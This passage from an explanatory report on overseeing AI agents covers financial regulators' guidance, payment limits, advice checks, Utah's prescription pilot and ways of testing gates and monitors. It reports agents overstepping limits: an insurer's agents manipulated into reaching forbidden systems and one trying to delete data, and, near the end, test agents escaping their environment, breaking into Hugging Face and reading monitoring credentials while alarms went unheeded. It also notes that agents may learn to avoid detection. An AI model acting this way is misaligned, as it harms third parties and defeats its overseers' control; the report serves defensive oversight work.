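Payments need the same protection. Suppose a fraudster gets 50 false suppliers onto the bank's list of known accounts, and each sends an invoice for 1,900 euros, which is below the 2,000 euros that the agent may pay on its own. The daily limit of 50,000 euros stops the 27th payment, but the bank has already lost 49,400 euros. Only the person responsible for the suppliers' details could have prevented this loss.

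The FSB's draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment. This is stricter than the signed, single-use authorisation in Authority-Inference Separation, which lets a program send an order after a separate check. It is also a lot of work if the agent makes hundreds of small payments a day, and a person who forwards them all will soon stop reading them. The draft addresses this danger elsewhere by telling institutions to investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Requiring a person only for large or unusual payments, as in the table, avoids some of the work and inattention.

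### When to let the agent act alone

A new agent has no track record to justify letting it place orders without approval, so the firm can start by having a person approve every order. The FSB's draft calls this "human-in-the-loop". The firm can later move to "human-on-the-loop", in which people step in periodically or when something looks wrong.

A firm should decide in advance what results would justify deploying an AI system. The FSB's draft generally prefers performance thresholds that institutions set before they see the results, because it is tempting afterwards to accept whatever the results were. In one of its case studies, a large international bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model did not consistently outperform the bank's existing non-AI model, and its training data did not represent the data it would encounter in use. The bank postponed the new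 model and kept the old one.

How long the first stage needs to last depends on how low a fault rate the firm wants to confirm. If a share *p* of the agent's orders is faulty, and the faults are independent, the chance of seeing no faults in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 orders without a fault, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are faulty. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 orders without a fault.

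This assumes that the reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only a share *r* of the faults, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). For example, if they catch half and find no faults in 300 orders, the firm can conclude only that fewer than about 2% of orders are faulty. The review can't measure how often the data feed is wrong, because the reviewers see the same labels as the agent. The firm has to measure that separately, by comparing a sample of labels with the depositary's records.

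The count also has to start again when the agent changes. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the FSB's final text, which warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that gives its fund-buying agent a tool for trading derivatives can't rely on 3,000 clean fund orders. The firm could have a person approve every derivative trade and let the agent keep buying funds alone, as long as tests show that the way it buys funds hasn't changed.

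The draft recommends recording when people override an agent and using the pattern to improve both the agent and the oversight. Using overrides to fix the gate's rules or train reviewers is safe enough, but an agent trained on them may learn to avoid detection instead of improving, as it may when trained on alarms. A firm that trains its agent this way should test it afterwards on cases that reviewers did not choose.

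### What the regulators' texts require

The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the text's 12 practices, four on governing AI across the organisation and eight on managing a system from its first assessment onwards. Their topics include data governance, human oversight, and the risks of relying on outside suppliers.

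The FSB's June draft already had 12 practices, and the revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. According to the Reuters report in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB's final version describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls they involve.

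The approval rows in the table are triggers of this kind. The suggestions about dual authorisation and payment systems come from the June draft, so a firm should check the October wording before citing them.

The FSB also removed the draft's suggestion that, as institutions use more agents, they adapt their human resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". In the final version, the FSB instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret predefined goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA.

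The comparison with employees had some use, because an agent, like a new employee, should have its own identity on the firm's systems, a manager who answers for it, and access only to what it needs. The draft recommends individual identifiers and minimum permissions specifically for agents, so a firm can keep these controls without relying on the comparison.

But it misleads in other ways. A human trader told to keep orders moving will probably understand that this doesn't mean splitting them to avoid a manager's review, but an agent may not. Employees also make mistakes one at a time, whereas a single change to a prompt can alter the behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight. Supervision that works for forty traders could therefore fail for one agent that serves forty clients.

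None of the FSB's practices is legally binding. The draft says it isn't intended to set an international standard or prescribe an approach, and DIGIT reports that the final version is also a flexible framework. Firms that follow it must still comply with national law. Even so, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors. It advises firms to compare their own arrangements with the list and to keep a central inventory of their AI systems. The inventory is a sensible first step because a firm can't assign owners to agents it doesn't know it has.

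In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its review *AI in financial services* (2026) four days after the FSB's final text. The review collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contacts with industry and testing programmes. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it creates no new rules, but the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI. Firms must therefore follow the rules that the examples illustrate, but not the examples themselves.

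Those rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. Under the duty, a firm remains responsible for what happens to its customers when it uses AI tools. The FCA also expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas. The review covers tools from outside suppliers and tools embedded in other systems, as well as those a firm builds itself, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The investor's firm would therefore still be responsible if it bought its agent from someone else.

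### An older rule for brokers

Since 2010, the market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers that have direct access to an exchange, or give their customers such access, to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer with a fast trading program can't replace them with its own.

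The customer's program is like an agent behind a gate. It can propose any order, but the broker controls the check. The rule already requires brokers to run such checks, which answers the common objection that external gates are impractical for automated trading.

However, the rule was written to separate a broker from its customers, and an agent may belong to the broker. If that agent has the password to the gate's settings, it can change the checks even though no outsider controls them. A broker that uses agents also needs to separate the people and programs inside the firm that trade from those that can edit the checks.

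In 2012, a fault in the automated trading systems of Knight Capital, a US broker, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars. According to the SEC's order on the case, 97 e-mails had warned of the problem, and nobody acted on them.

No AI agent was involved, but the figures are useful for setting thresholds. Four million orders in 45 minutes is almost 1,500 a second. The loss averaged about 115 dollars per order, so a person who looked at any one order might have seen little reason for alarm. A limit on the total number or value of orders would have been more useful than a limit on each order.

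Knight's loss averaged more than 10 million dollars a minute. At that rate, a firm would lose over 50 million dollars while a reviewer spent five minutes considering an alarm. For fast trading, the gate therefore has to stop orders automatically when a total is exceeded, and people can investigate afterwards. At Knight's average order rate, an automatic stop at 1,000 orders would have triggered in under a second. A firm that normally sends thousands of orders a second would need a higher limit, which it could base on its busiest ordinary days.

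The problem with the 97 e-mails was organisational more than technical. A warning sent to a group can easily become nobody's responsibility. In the table, the duty officer answers every alarm and has the authority to stop the agent without asking its owner. The firm can check that this works by tracking how many alarms get a reply and how quickly.

### How far practice lags

Financial firms are already using agents, though many are still piloting them. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey reported in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52% of respondents from the financial sector said they were actively adopting agents, including 29% who were running pilots and 23% who had gone further.

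PYMNTS reports research by its own data arm in which 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. The article gives no sample size, and a figure like this counts a tool that summarises documents the same as an agent that moves money. In the same company's research, 30% of financial firms named poor or fragmented data as their largest obstacle to using more AI. The second figure is more worrying for a firm that wants an external gate, because the gate needs the same data.

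Large banks seem cautious about giving agents much freedom. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, but said that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns. The Financial Stability Board's draft also found that banks were moving more slowly on core financial decisions than on internal operations.

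A firm can be cautious about what agents may do and still oversee its existing agents poorly. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process to test and approve new uses of AI, which left gaps in their records.

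The review reports these failures at "some firms" but gives no number, so it doesn't show how common they are. The survey figures don't show this either, because they measure how many firms use AI, not how many have agents that must pass an independent check.

Testing can reveal a gap before customers are affected. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The company could still change the agents' permissions at that stage.

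### When many firms depend on one supplier

A firm can assign every job well and still share a weakness with its competitors. The FSB's November 2024 report listed dependence on a few suppliers among the ways AI could increase risk to the whole financial system, as summarised in Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The June 2026 draft warned that shared models and data could lead institutions to behave alike and make a downturn worse, according to The Asian Banker.

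For example, suppose each of twenty asset managers has a 2% chance per year of receiving a faully model update that makes its agents sell good funds. On average, 0.4 firms a year are affected (20 × 0.02), whether or not they share a supplier. With twenty independent suppliers, there is a 33% chance that at least one firm is affected in a given year, but practically no chance that all twenty are. With one shared supplier, there is a 2% chance that all twenty are affected at once.

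Each firm faces the same risk whether it shares a supplier with the others or not, so none has a strong reason to pay more for an unusual one. The market is worse off when they all share one supplier, because twenty firms selling the same funds on the same day can push prices down and cause other firms to sell.

A firm can reduce its own exposure by using fixed rules in the gate wherever they are enough, and by keeping a way to trade by hand if the supplier's service fails. Changing suppliers helps less than it appears to, because different developers' models often make the same mistakes.

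"The Agentic Regulator" proposes that regulators run their own monitoring agents. The best argument for this is that only someone who can see many firms can detect that they are all making the same error. The investor's firm sees its own forty orders for a mislabelled fund, which look normal, but a regulator could see that thirty firms' agents had started buying the same fund in the same week.

A regulator would struggle to monitor every action that firms' agents take. Suppose it oversaw 200 firms, and the agents at each firm took a total of 10,000 actions a day. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic reported for the gate in its coding agent, those two million actions would produce about 8,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 667 hours a day, the work of more than 80 full-time staff. The regulator could more realistically monitor totals,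 such as how much of each fund all the firms' agents are buying, and ask for details only when a total looks odd.

Regulators would also need comparable data, which they don't yet have. An FSB report from October 2025 found that authorities' monitoring of AI in finance was still at a very early stage, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025). The obstacles included high costs, no agreed definitions of AI, and data that was hard to compare between countries.

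Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to improve its supervision. Using AI to help supervisors is a smaller step than running agents that continuously monitor firms, and it would let the FCA learn how reliable such tools are before depending on them.

A monitoring agent at the regulator should be able to read firms' records but not block their orders. If it could block orders, a single fault could stop trading at every firm at once, the kind of shared weakness it was meant to detect. Firms might also take less care with their own gates if they expected the regulator to catch their mistakes.

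The regulator's choice of data matters as much as its choice of model. It could collect each fund's holdings from the depositaries and compare them with the labels in the firms' logs. A single comparison would protect the clients of every firm that had bought the investor's fund. If the regulator took its labels from the same feed as the firms, the labels would match even if the feed was wrong.

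## Checking advice that a person will act on

Suppose the investor places her own orders and asks the firm's agent only for advice. The agent recommends a fund, and she buys 40,000 euros of it through her own bank. Her order never reaches the firm's gate, so the firm could only have blocked the advice before she read it. She may also act on the advice a month later, after the facts behind it have changed.

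Advice is harder to check than an order. An order names a fund and an amount, so a program can calculate that the order would leave an investor with 41% of her portfolio in shares. Advice can be fluent and accurate in every sentence but still wrong for the reader. "This fund has returned 9% a year" may be true, but it is a poor reason to buy if the reader needs the money in two years.

### Five ways to check advice

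| Check | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all advice before release | Can catch poor judgement before the client reads it | Takes 833 hours for 10,000 pieces of advice at five minutes each |
| Automatic suitability rules | Cover all advice at almost no cost | Trust the client's recorded answers, and miss anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| A person reviews a sample afterwards | Is affordable, and gives an estimate of the error rate | Clients may already have acted |
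| Repeated-question audit | Finds unstable advice even when nobody knows the right answer | Advice can be stable and wrong |
| Follow-up of outcomes | Uses what actually happened to the client | Is slow, and luck can hide bad advice |

Automatic rules work better if the agent first submits a form, as it would for an order, and writes its advice only after the gate has approved the form. A further check still has to compare the advice with the form, because the agent could get a share fund approved and then describe it as "about as safe as a savings account".

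Outcomes are easy to misread. If share prices rise, an investor with 41% in shares makes money and has no reason to complain. The firm should therefore compare the risk she took with the risk she agreed to, whether or not she made a profit.

### Suitability and the client's own answers

Financial regulators require advice to be suitable. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) write in *Same Person, Different Advice* that, in practice, advice must follow from what clients say about their goals, their circumstances and their willingness to take risk. An automatic rule can compare the recommended share of stocks with the client's stated willingness, but people don't always give the same answer. When a US survey asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take, 41% changed their choice among the four options.

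Bakshi and colleagues tested how much this matters for advice. They gave seven language models from five companies the details of 800 households from the survey and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept everything else the same. Including later tests, they collected 77,014 replies.

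The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the swings came mainly from the clients' answers rather than from randomness in the models. The swings were largest for clients under 40, at about 20 points, compared with 10 for clients aged 60 and over.

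The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, which gave some people good reason to change their minds. But the advice changed just as much, by 11 to 18 points, for 171 people in another study who answered twice within six months with no crisis in between.

Advice should move somewhat when the answer changes, because the answer does contain information. Classical test theory, a statistical theory of measurement error, gives a formula for how far to trust it:

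weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. In the survey these were 0.47 and 0.21, so the weight is 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33. If a client's answer changes by one level, the adviser's estimate of her attitude should change by a third of a level.

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The comparison assumes that a model's advice when told the answer is very reliable reflects its judgment of how attitude should affect advice. It also assumes the answers are as unreliable as the survey suggests. If ρ were 0.8, the ratio would be only 1.1 to 1.5.

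A check that relies on the investor's stated risk tolerance will not detect any of this. Suppose she chooses a cautious answer in March and the next riskier one in April, and the agent recommends 20% in shares and then 48%. Each recommendation matches the answer on file, so the check approves both. This is the same problem as a false data feed, except that the data comes from the client. Her written mandate is more stable because it changes only when she signs a new one, but the firm may have set the mandate's 30% limit after asking her a similar question.

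Bakshi and colleagues tried two remedies on 200 of the households. In the first, they warned the model that such answers are unreliable. In the second, they asked the client whether a changed answer was deliberate, and a script supplied the reply.

| What the adviser does | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a real change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 33.5 points |
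| Advises after a warning about unreliable answers | 17.8 points | About half as much |
| Asks one question first | 1.9 points | 12% more |

The warning made the models respond less to both mistakes and real changes. In the main survey test, it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk, which overrides a choice that belongs to the client. Asking the client worked much better, although the scripted replies were clear and a real client may be unsure.

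As part of its check, the investor's firm can keep her earlier answers and, when a new one differs, hold the advice until she confirms the change. It can also rerun each recommendation with the neighbouring answer and send the advice to a person if the result changes by more than, say, 15 points. The cost is small, as the main audit took about 47,000 requests and $98 in fees.

### Satisfied clients and good advice

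Client complaints can reveal poor advice only if clients can recognise it. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could. Each of the 64 participants played an investor from a written description, told an AI adviser about their preferences, discussed four stocks with it and ranked the stocks. The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

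Participants whose adviser knew nothing about their preferences scored 0.11 on average, and those with a personalised adviser scored 0.31. Within the personalised group, the score was 0.48 when the adviser had understood more than half of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had not. The negative score means the advice steered people towards the wrong stocks.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two advisers. On a seven-point scale for understanding their needs, they gave the personalised adviser 5.72 and the one without their preferences 5.76. Only one of seven ratings, for providing the necessary financial knowledge, clearly favoured the personalised adviser.

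In a second comparison, people were more willing to reuse a cheerful adviser than a cautious one. Their rankings were worse with the cheerful adviser (0.12 against 0.26), which tended to stress a stock's good points and overlook serious drawbacks. With about 30 people in each comparison, the difference in ranking quality could be due to chance. The participants were also playing a role with no money at stake, and the advisers ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small, old model. Even so, a firm should not treat satisfaction scores or a lack of complaints as evidence that its advice is suitable.

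How often clients follow the advice is not much better as a measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CONV-FINRE*, separate what a client chose from what would have served her. Ten participants made simulated purchases among ten stocks over 30 days. From each person's choices, the researchers estimated how strongly that person disliked risk, and then scored every stock as

recent return − *a* × variance − *b* × largest fall,

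where *a* and *b* are the person's estimated dislike of price swings and of losses. They then asked language models to rank the stocks for each person, and measured how well the rankings fitted these scores and how often the top stock was the one the person had bought.

| Ranking | Fit with the person's estimated interests (1 is best) | Top stock matches the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% |
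| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| XuanYuan3-70B, trained on financial text | 0.92 | 54% |

Of the seven models, XuanYuan3 best predicted people's purchases, but Llama served their estimated interests better. XuanYuan3 matched those interests less well when it could also read a person's earlier choices.

The evidence is thin because the test covered only ten people and used a scale on which random order already scores 0.73. The estimates of people's interests also come from the same purchases they are supposed to correct, and in this test they mostly favoured stocks that had recently gone up. Wang and colleagues therefore show that the two goals can conflict, but not which advice was good. The danger for the investor's firm is an agent that learns from what she accepts. If she once bought a fashionable fund in a hurry, the agent may keep offering her similar ones.

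### A physician signs off the advice

Physicians often supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients while the physician remains responsible. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, apply this arrangement to g-AMIE, a medical AI system from Google:

1. The system asks the patient about symptoms and medical history in a text chat. It must not suggest a diagnosis or treatment, and a separate component checks each message and removes any such advice.
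2. It writes a summary for the physician, with possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the summary beside the full transcript and edits it if necessary.
4. The physician either approves the message to the patient or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The component that checks messages is only a guardrail. The patient gets no individual advice until the physician approves it, which the physician can do hours later without having followed the chat.

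Vedadi and colleagues tested this on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. They compared the AI system with two groups of clinicians doing the same job under the same restrictions, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of physicians with less than five years of independent practice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the work. The AI system did better than both groups at interviewing patients, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the decisions after review were better too. Reviewing its work took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

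The comparison favours the AI system, since clinicians are normally allowed to advise the patients they interview. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study also doesn't show how well physicians would review real cases after months of routine approvals.

The physician can check the summary against the transcript, but the transcript can't contain the answer to a question the system never asked. The physician also sees the proposed diagnosis before forming a view, which makes automation bias more likely. A clinic could hide the proposed diagnosis until the physician has read the transcript and written down their own.

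### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, physician review of AI prescription renewals before release is only a temporary stage. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic's AI system, for $4 each. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system may not start new prescriptions or change a treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the eligible medicines exclude pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables.

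A prescription renewal is more like a transaction than most advice is, because the system sends it to a pharmacy and a gate can hold it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages for each group of medicines. Physicians review the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

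TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah published for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

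The latest figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI system completed fewer than 600. Each group of medicines needs 250 requests to leave the first stage, so at most nine groups can have done so. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the system. An error rate can't be calculated without the total number reviewed. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events, but the state has only begun to review those claims, using ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic.

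Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians judged each renewal from information the system had collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, the system and the physician can both approve a dangerous combination. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers noted in JAMA Internal Medicine that public documents don't show whether the system can read laboratory results or physicians' notes. For such medicines, the gate could require a signed result directly from the laboratory, much as the investor's firm asks the depositary.

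A fixed number of reviews is a poor test of readiness on its own. If physicians had doubts about 9% of 250 recommended renewals, about 22 patients would have needed a closer look. Even 250 reviews that found no errors would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. The error rate for each group of medicines should therefore also have to stay below a limit that the state sets in advance.

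In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. It argued that a renewal is a time to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which answers the objection only for the first stage.

### Advice in an industrial plant

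An AI system can also give an engineer a correct diagnosis but bad advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor losing its cooling, where the system may identify the fault but recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late to prevent an accident.

Their framework therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. The system has to state its advice as a structured record, which includes the action, the evidence for it and a fallback. A program compares the record with a profile of the plant, which contains its procedures and its safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe under stated conditions. The advice has to pass five tests:

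1. The record is complete and refers to real parts of the plant.
2. The evidence is valid, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The advice addresses the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
4. The procedures allow the action, and the system has the authority to propose it.
5. A simulation or fixed rule shows no unacceptable physical consequences within a set period.

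Only advice that passes all five tests gets an overall score. Otherwise, with the framework's weights, advice that completely failed the fourth test but was otherwise perfect would average 0.80 out of 1 and could rank above safe but less useful advice.

The allowed actions depend on the system's role. A purely advisory system may explain a problem and recommend checks, while a supervised one may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. Bad sensor data or unusual conditions can restrict these actions further, but the system can't expand them by claiming an emergency. If the evidence is poor, the right advice may be to wait, verify a reading or call someone with more authority, all of which the framework allows.

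Misra and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI company Refiant, have published profiles for a reactor and a distillation column but no results for any model. Nobody yet knows how often AI systems pair a correct diagnosis with an unacceptable action. The verdict also depends on the profile, so an out-of-date procedure or a wrong safety limit in it would let bad advice through.

The investor's firm could borrow the rule that good marks elsewhere can't make up for a failed test. A recommendation that breaks her 30% limit should fail, however low the fund's fees and however clear the explanation.

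### Ground truth, delay and liability

In all three fields, the check depends on facts that the adviser didn't create and may not be able to verify, such as a client's answer about risk, a patient's list of medicines or a reading from a flow meter. The fields differ in how people find out whether the advice was right, how long the advice can wait and who is responsible for it.

| | Finance | Medicine | Industry |
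|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | No single correct portfolio, and returns depend partly on luck | Tests or the course of the illness may settle a diagnosis | A simulation can test many actions beforehand, if its model of the plant is right |
| Acceptable delay | Often a day or more | Days for many renewals, minutes in an emergency | Sometimes only minutes |
| Who answers for the advice | The firm | The physician who approves it, but unclear when a system renews alone | The plant and the people who approve the action |

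The choice of check depends on the field. A financial firm can hold advice while it asks the client another question, but it can't rely on returns to judge whether the advice was suitable. A plant may have no time for a second opinion during a fault, so its engineers have to write and test the rules beforehand. A clinic can compare advice with later test results if someone follows up with the patient.

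Liability is clearest when a named person approves the advice. With g-AMIE, the physician remains accountable for the decision. In Utah, once the system renews prescriptions alone, responsibility could fall on the developer, the physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. But its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the article in JAMA Internal Medicine. The agreement also frees the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, so a harmed patient may lack the evidence to prove what went wrong.

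## Testing the checks, stopping the agent and using outside auditors

The investor's firm may go months without an alarm, either because its agent has behaved well or because a check has stopped working. To find out which, the firm has to cause some faults on purpose.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend regularly testing agents with significant authority under realistic and hostile conditions. The tests show whether the agent keeps to its restrictions, waits for human approval and resists attempts to expand its authority. The firm deploying the agent also has to test the gate, the monitor and the people who answer alarms, because they have to work when the agent fails.

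### Five tests

Most of the tests belong in a safe copy of the system, with the same gate, rules and monitor but a simulated broker and passwords that work nowhere else. Lu advises testers who relax controls inside a test area to keep enforcing a boundary around it. This matters because the Hugging Face breach, described below, began as a test.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
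|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | Mixes bad orders, such as one that takes a client to 41% in shares, into ordinary ones | The gate refuses them, or an alarm goes off and someone answers it |
| False records | Relabels a share fund as a debt fund in the copy of the data feed | The second source contradicts the feed, and the gate holds the order |
| Disabled sensor | Cuts the monitor off from the approval system | The monitor reports within minutes that it can't see approvals |
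| Unavailable gate | Shuts the gate down while the agent is working | No order reaches the broker, and staff switch to the manual route |
| Rule change | Logs in as the agent and tries to raise the 30% limit to 50% | The attempt fails, and the duty officer gets an alarm |

The tester should run the false-records test twice, first with only the feed falsified, then with the second source changed to match, so that nothing contradicts the false label. The gate can't detect the error in the second run, but the firm can check that its exposure limits still hold. If the looser cap that applies after confirmation is 20,000 euros in any one fund, an order for 40,000 euros should shrink to 20,000.

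A sensor can also fail by repeating its last reading, which is easier to mistake for normal operation than no reading at all, so the tester should freeze the price feed as well as disconnect it. A gate that answers very slowly may cause more trouble than one that is down, because a programmer may have set the order program to go ahead if no reply arrives in ten seconds.

The firm needs an unannounced drill to find out whether the duty officer answers an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, because tests on the safe copy can't show this. Only one or two people should know about the drill, which uses a harmless planted alarm.

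### Five measures

Suppose the firm runs 300 seeded faults and 600 good orders through the copy. It could report the results like this:

| Measure | Meaning | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the agent's known routes to an effect that pass through the check | 9 of 10 routes, or 90% |
| Detection rate | Share of seeded faults that the check refuses or flags | 285 of 300, or 95% |
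| Time to detection | From the fault to the alarm | Median 4 minutes, slowest 3 hours |
| Time to stop | From the alarm until the agent can do nothing more | Median 20 minutes, slowest 6 hours |
| Legitimate work blocked | Share of good orders that the check refuses or delays | 12 of 600, or 2% |

None of these figures is enough alone. A gate that refuses everything detects every fault, but it also blocks every legitimate action. The 95% detection rate applies only to faults that reach the check, so if a tenth of faults bypass it, the firm catches 85.5% of all faults (0.90 × 0.95). The times leave out the 15 faults that nobody detected, so the firm should report that number beside them.

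Time to stop can be expressed as the value of the orders the agents place before they stop. If they place two orders a minute, averaging 5,000 euros each, a stop that takes 20 minutes lets through 40 orders worth 200,000 euros in total, and one that takes six hours lets through 3.6 million euros' worth.

### How many faults to plant

The 3/*n* rule used for a new agent's orders also applies to seeded faults. If a check catches all 100 seeded faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 tests without a miss.

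However, a good check can fail if the firm requires a perfect result. A check that misses 0.5% of faults, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 tests without a miss just 22% of the time. The firm can allow a few misses if it runs more tests.

| Misses allowed | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The same check would pass the longest of these tests 39% of the time. The firm has to choose a row before it starts, because the 95% no longer holds if it keeps adding tests until the results look good enough.

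The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Sending the same order to a fixed rule 300 times counts as one test, because the answer will be the same every time. If a check catches all 300 planted faults, but they are 60 each of five types, the result shows only that the miss rate for any one type is below about 4.9%. If false labels are the greatest danger, the firm should plant about 300 of those.

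Even a large test covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Real incidents can reveal other weaknesses, including in how people respond to an alarm.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

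Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that several security tools had produced signals, but Hugging Face neither connected them nor raised their priority as it should have. The agents' last recorded action came on 13 July, after staff had cut network access. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

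OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. The table draws on the company's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
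| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to a shared service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm at 12:03 UTC reported unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

On 27 June, the monitor correctly raised an alarm, but the tests continued. A test of the monitor that measured only its detection rate would have counted that alarm as a success. The firm should therefore track the response to each seeded fault until somebody stops the agent.

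The response on 19 July took 5 hours and 34 minutes. OpenAI reports that in that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials may be able to interfere with the alarms, so a firm should keep them somewhere the agent's systems can't reach.

OpenAI connected the alarm to Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company that day and went public the next. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alarms, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, but it removes the option of leaving an agent running because the evidence is unclear.

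OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because it is much easier to build a monitor that catches a known attack than one that catches a new attack.

### The Medicare portal and ROME

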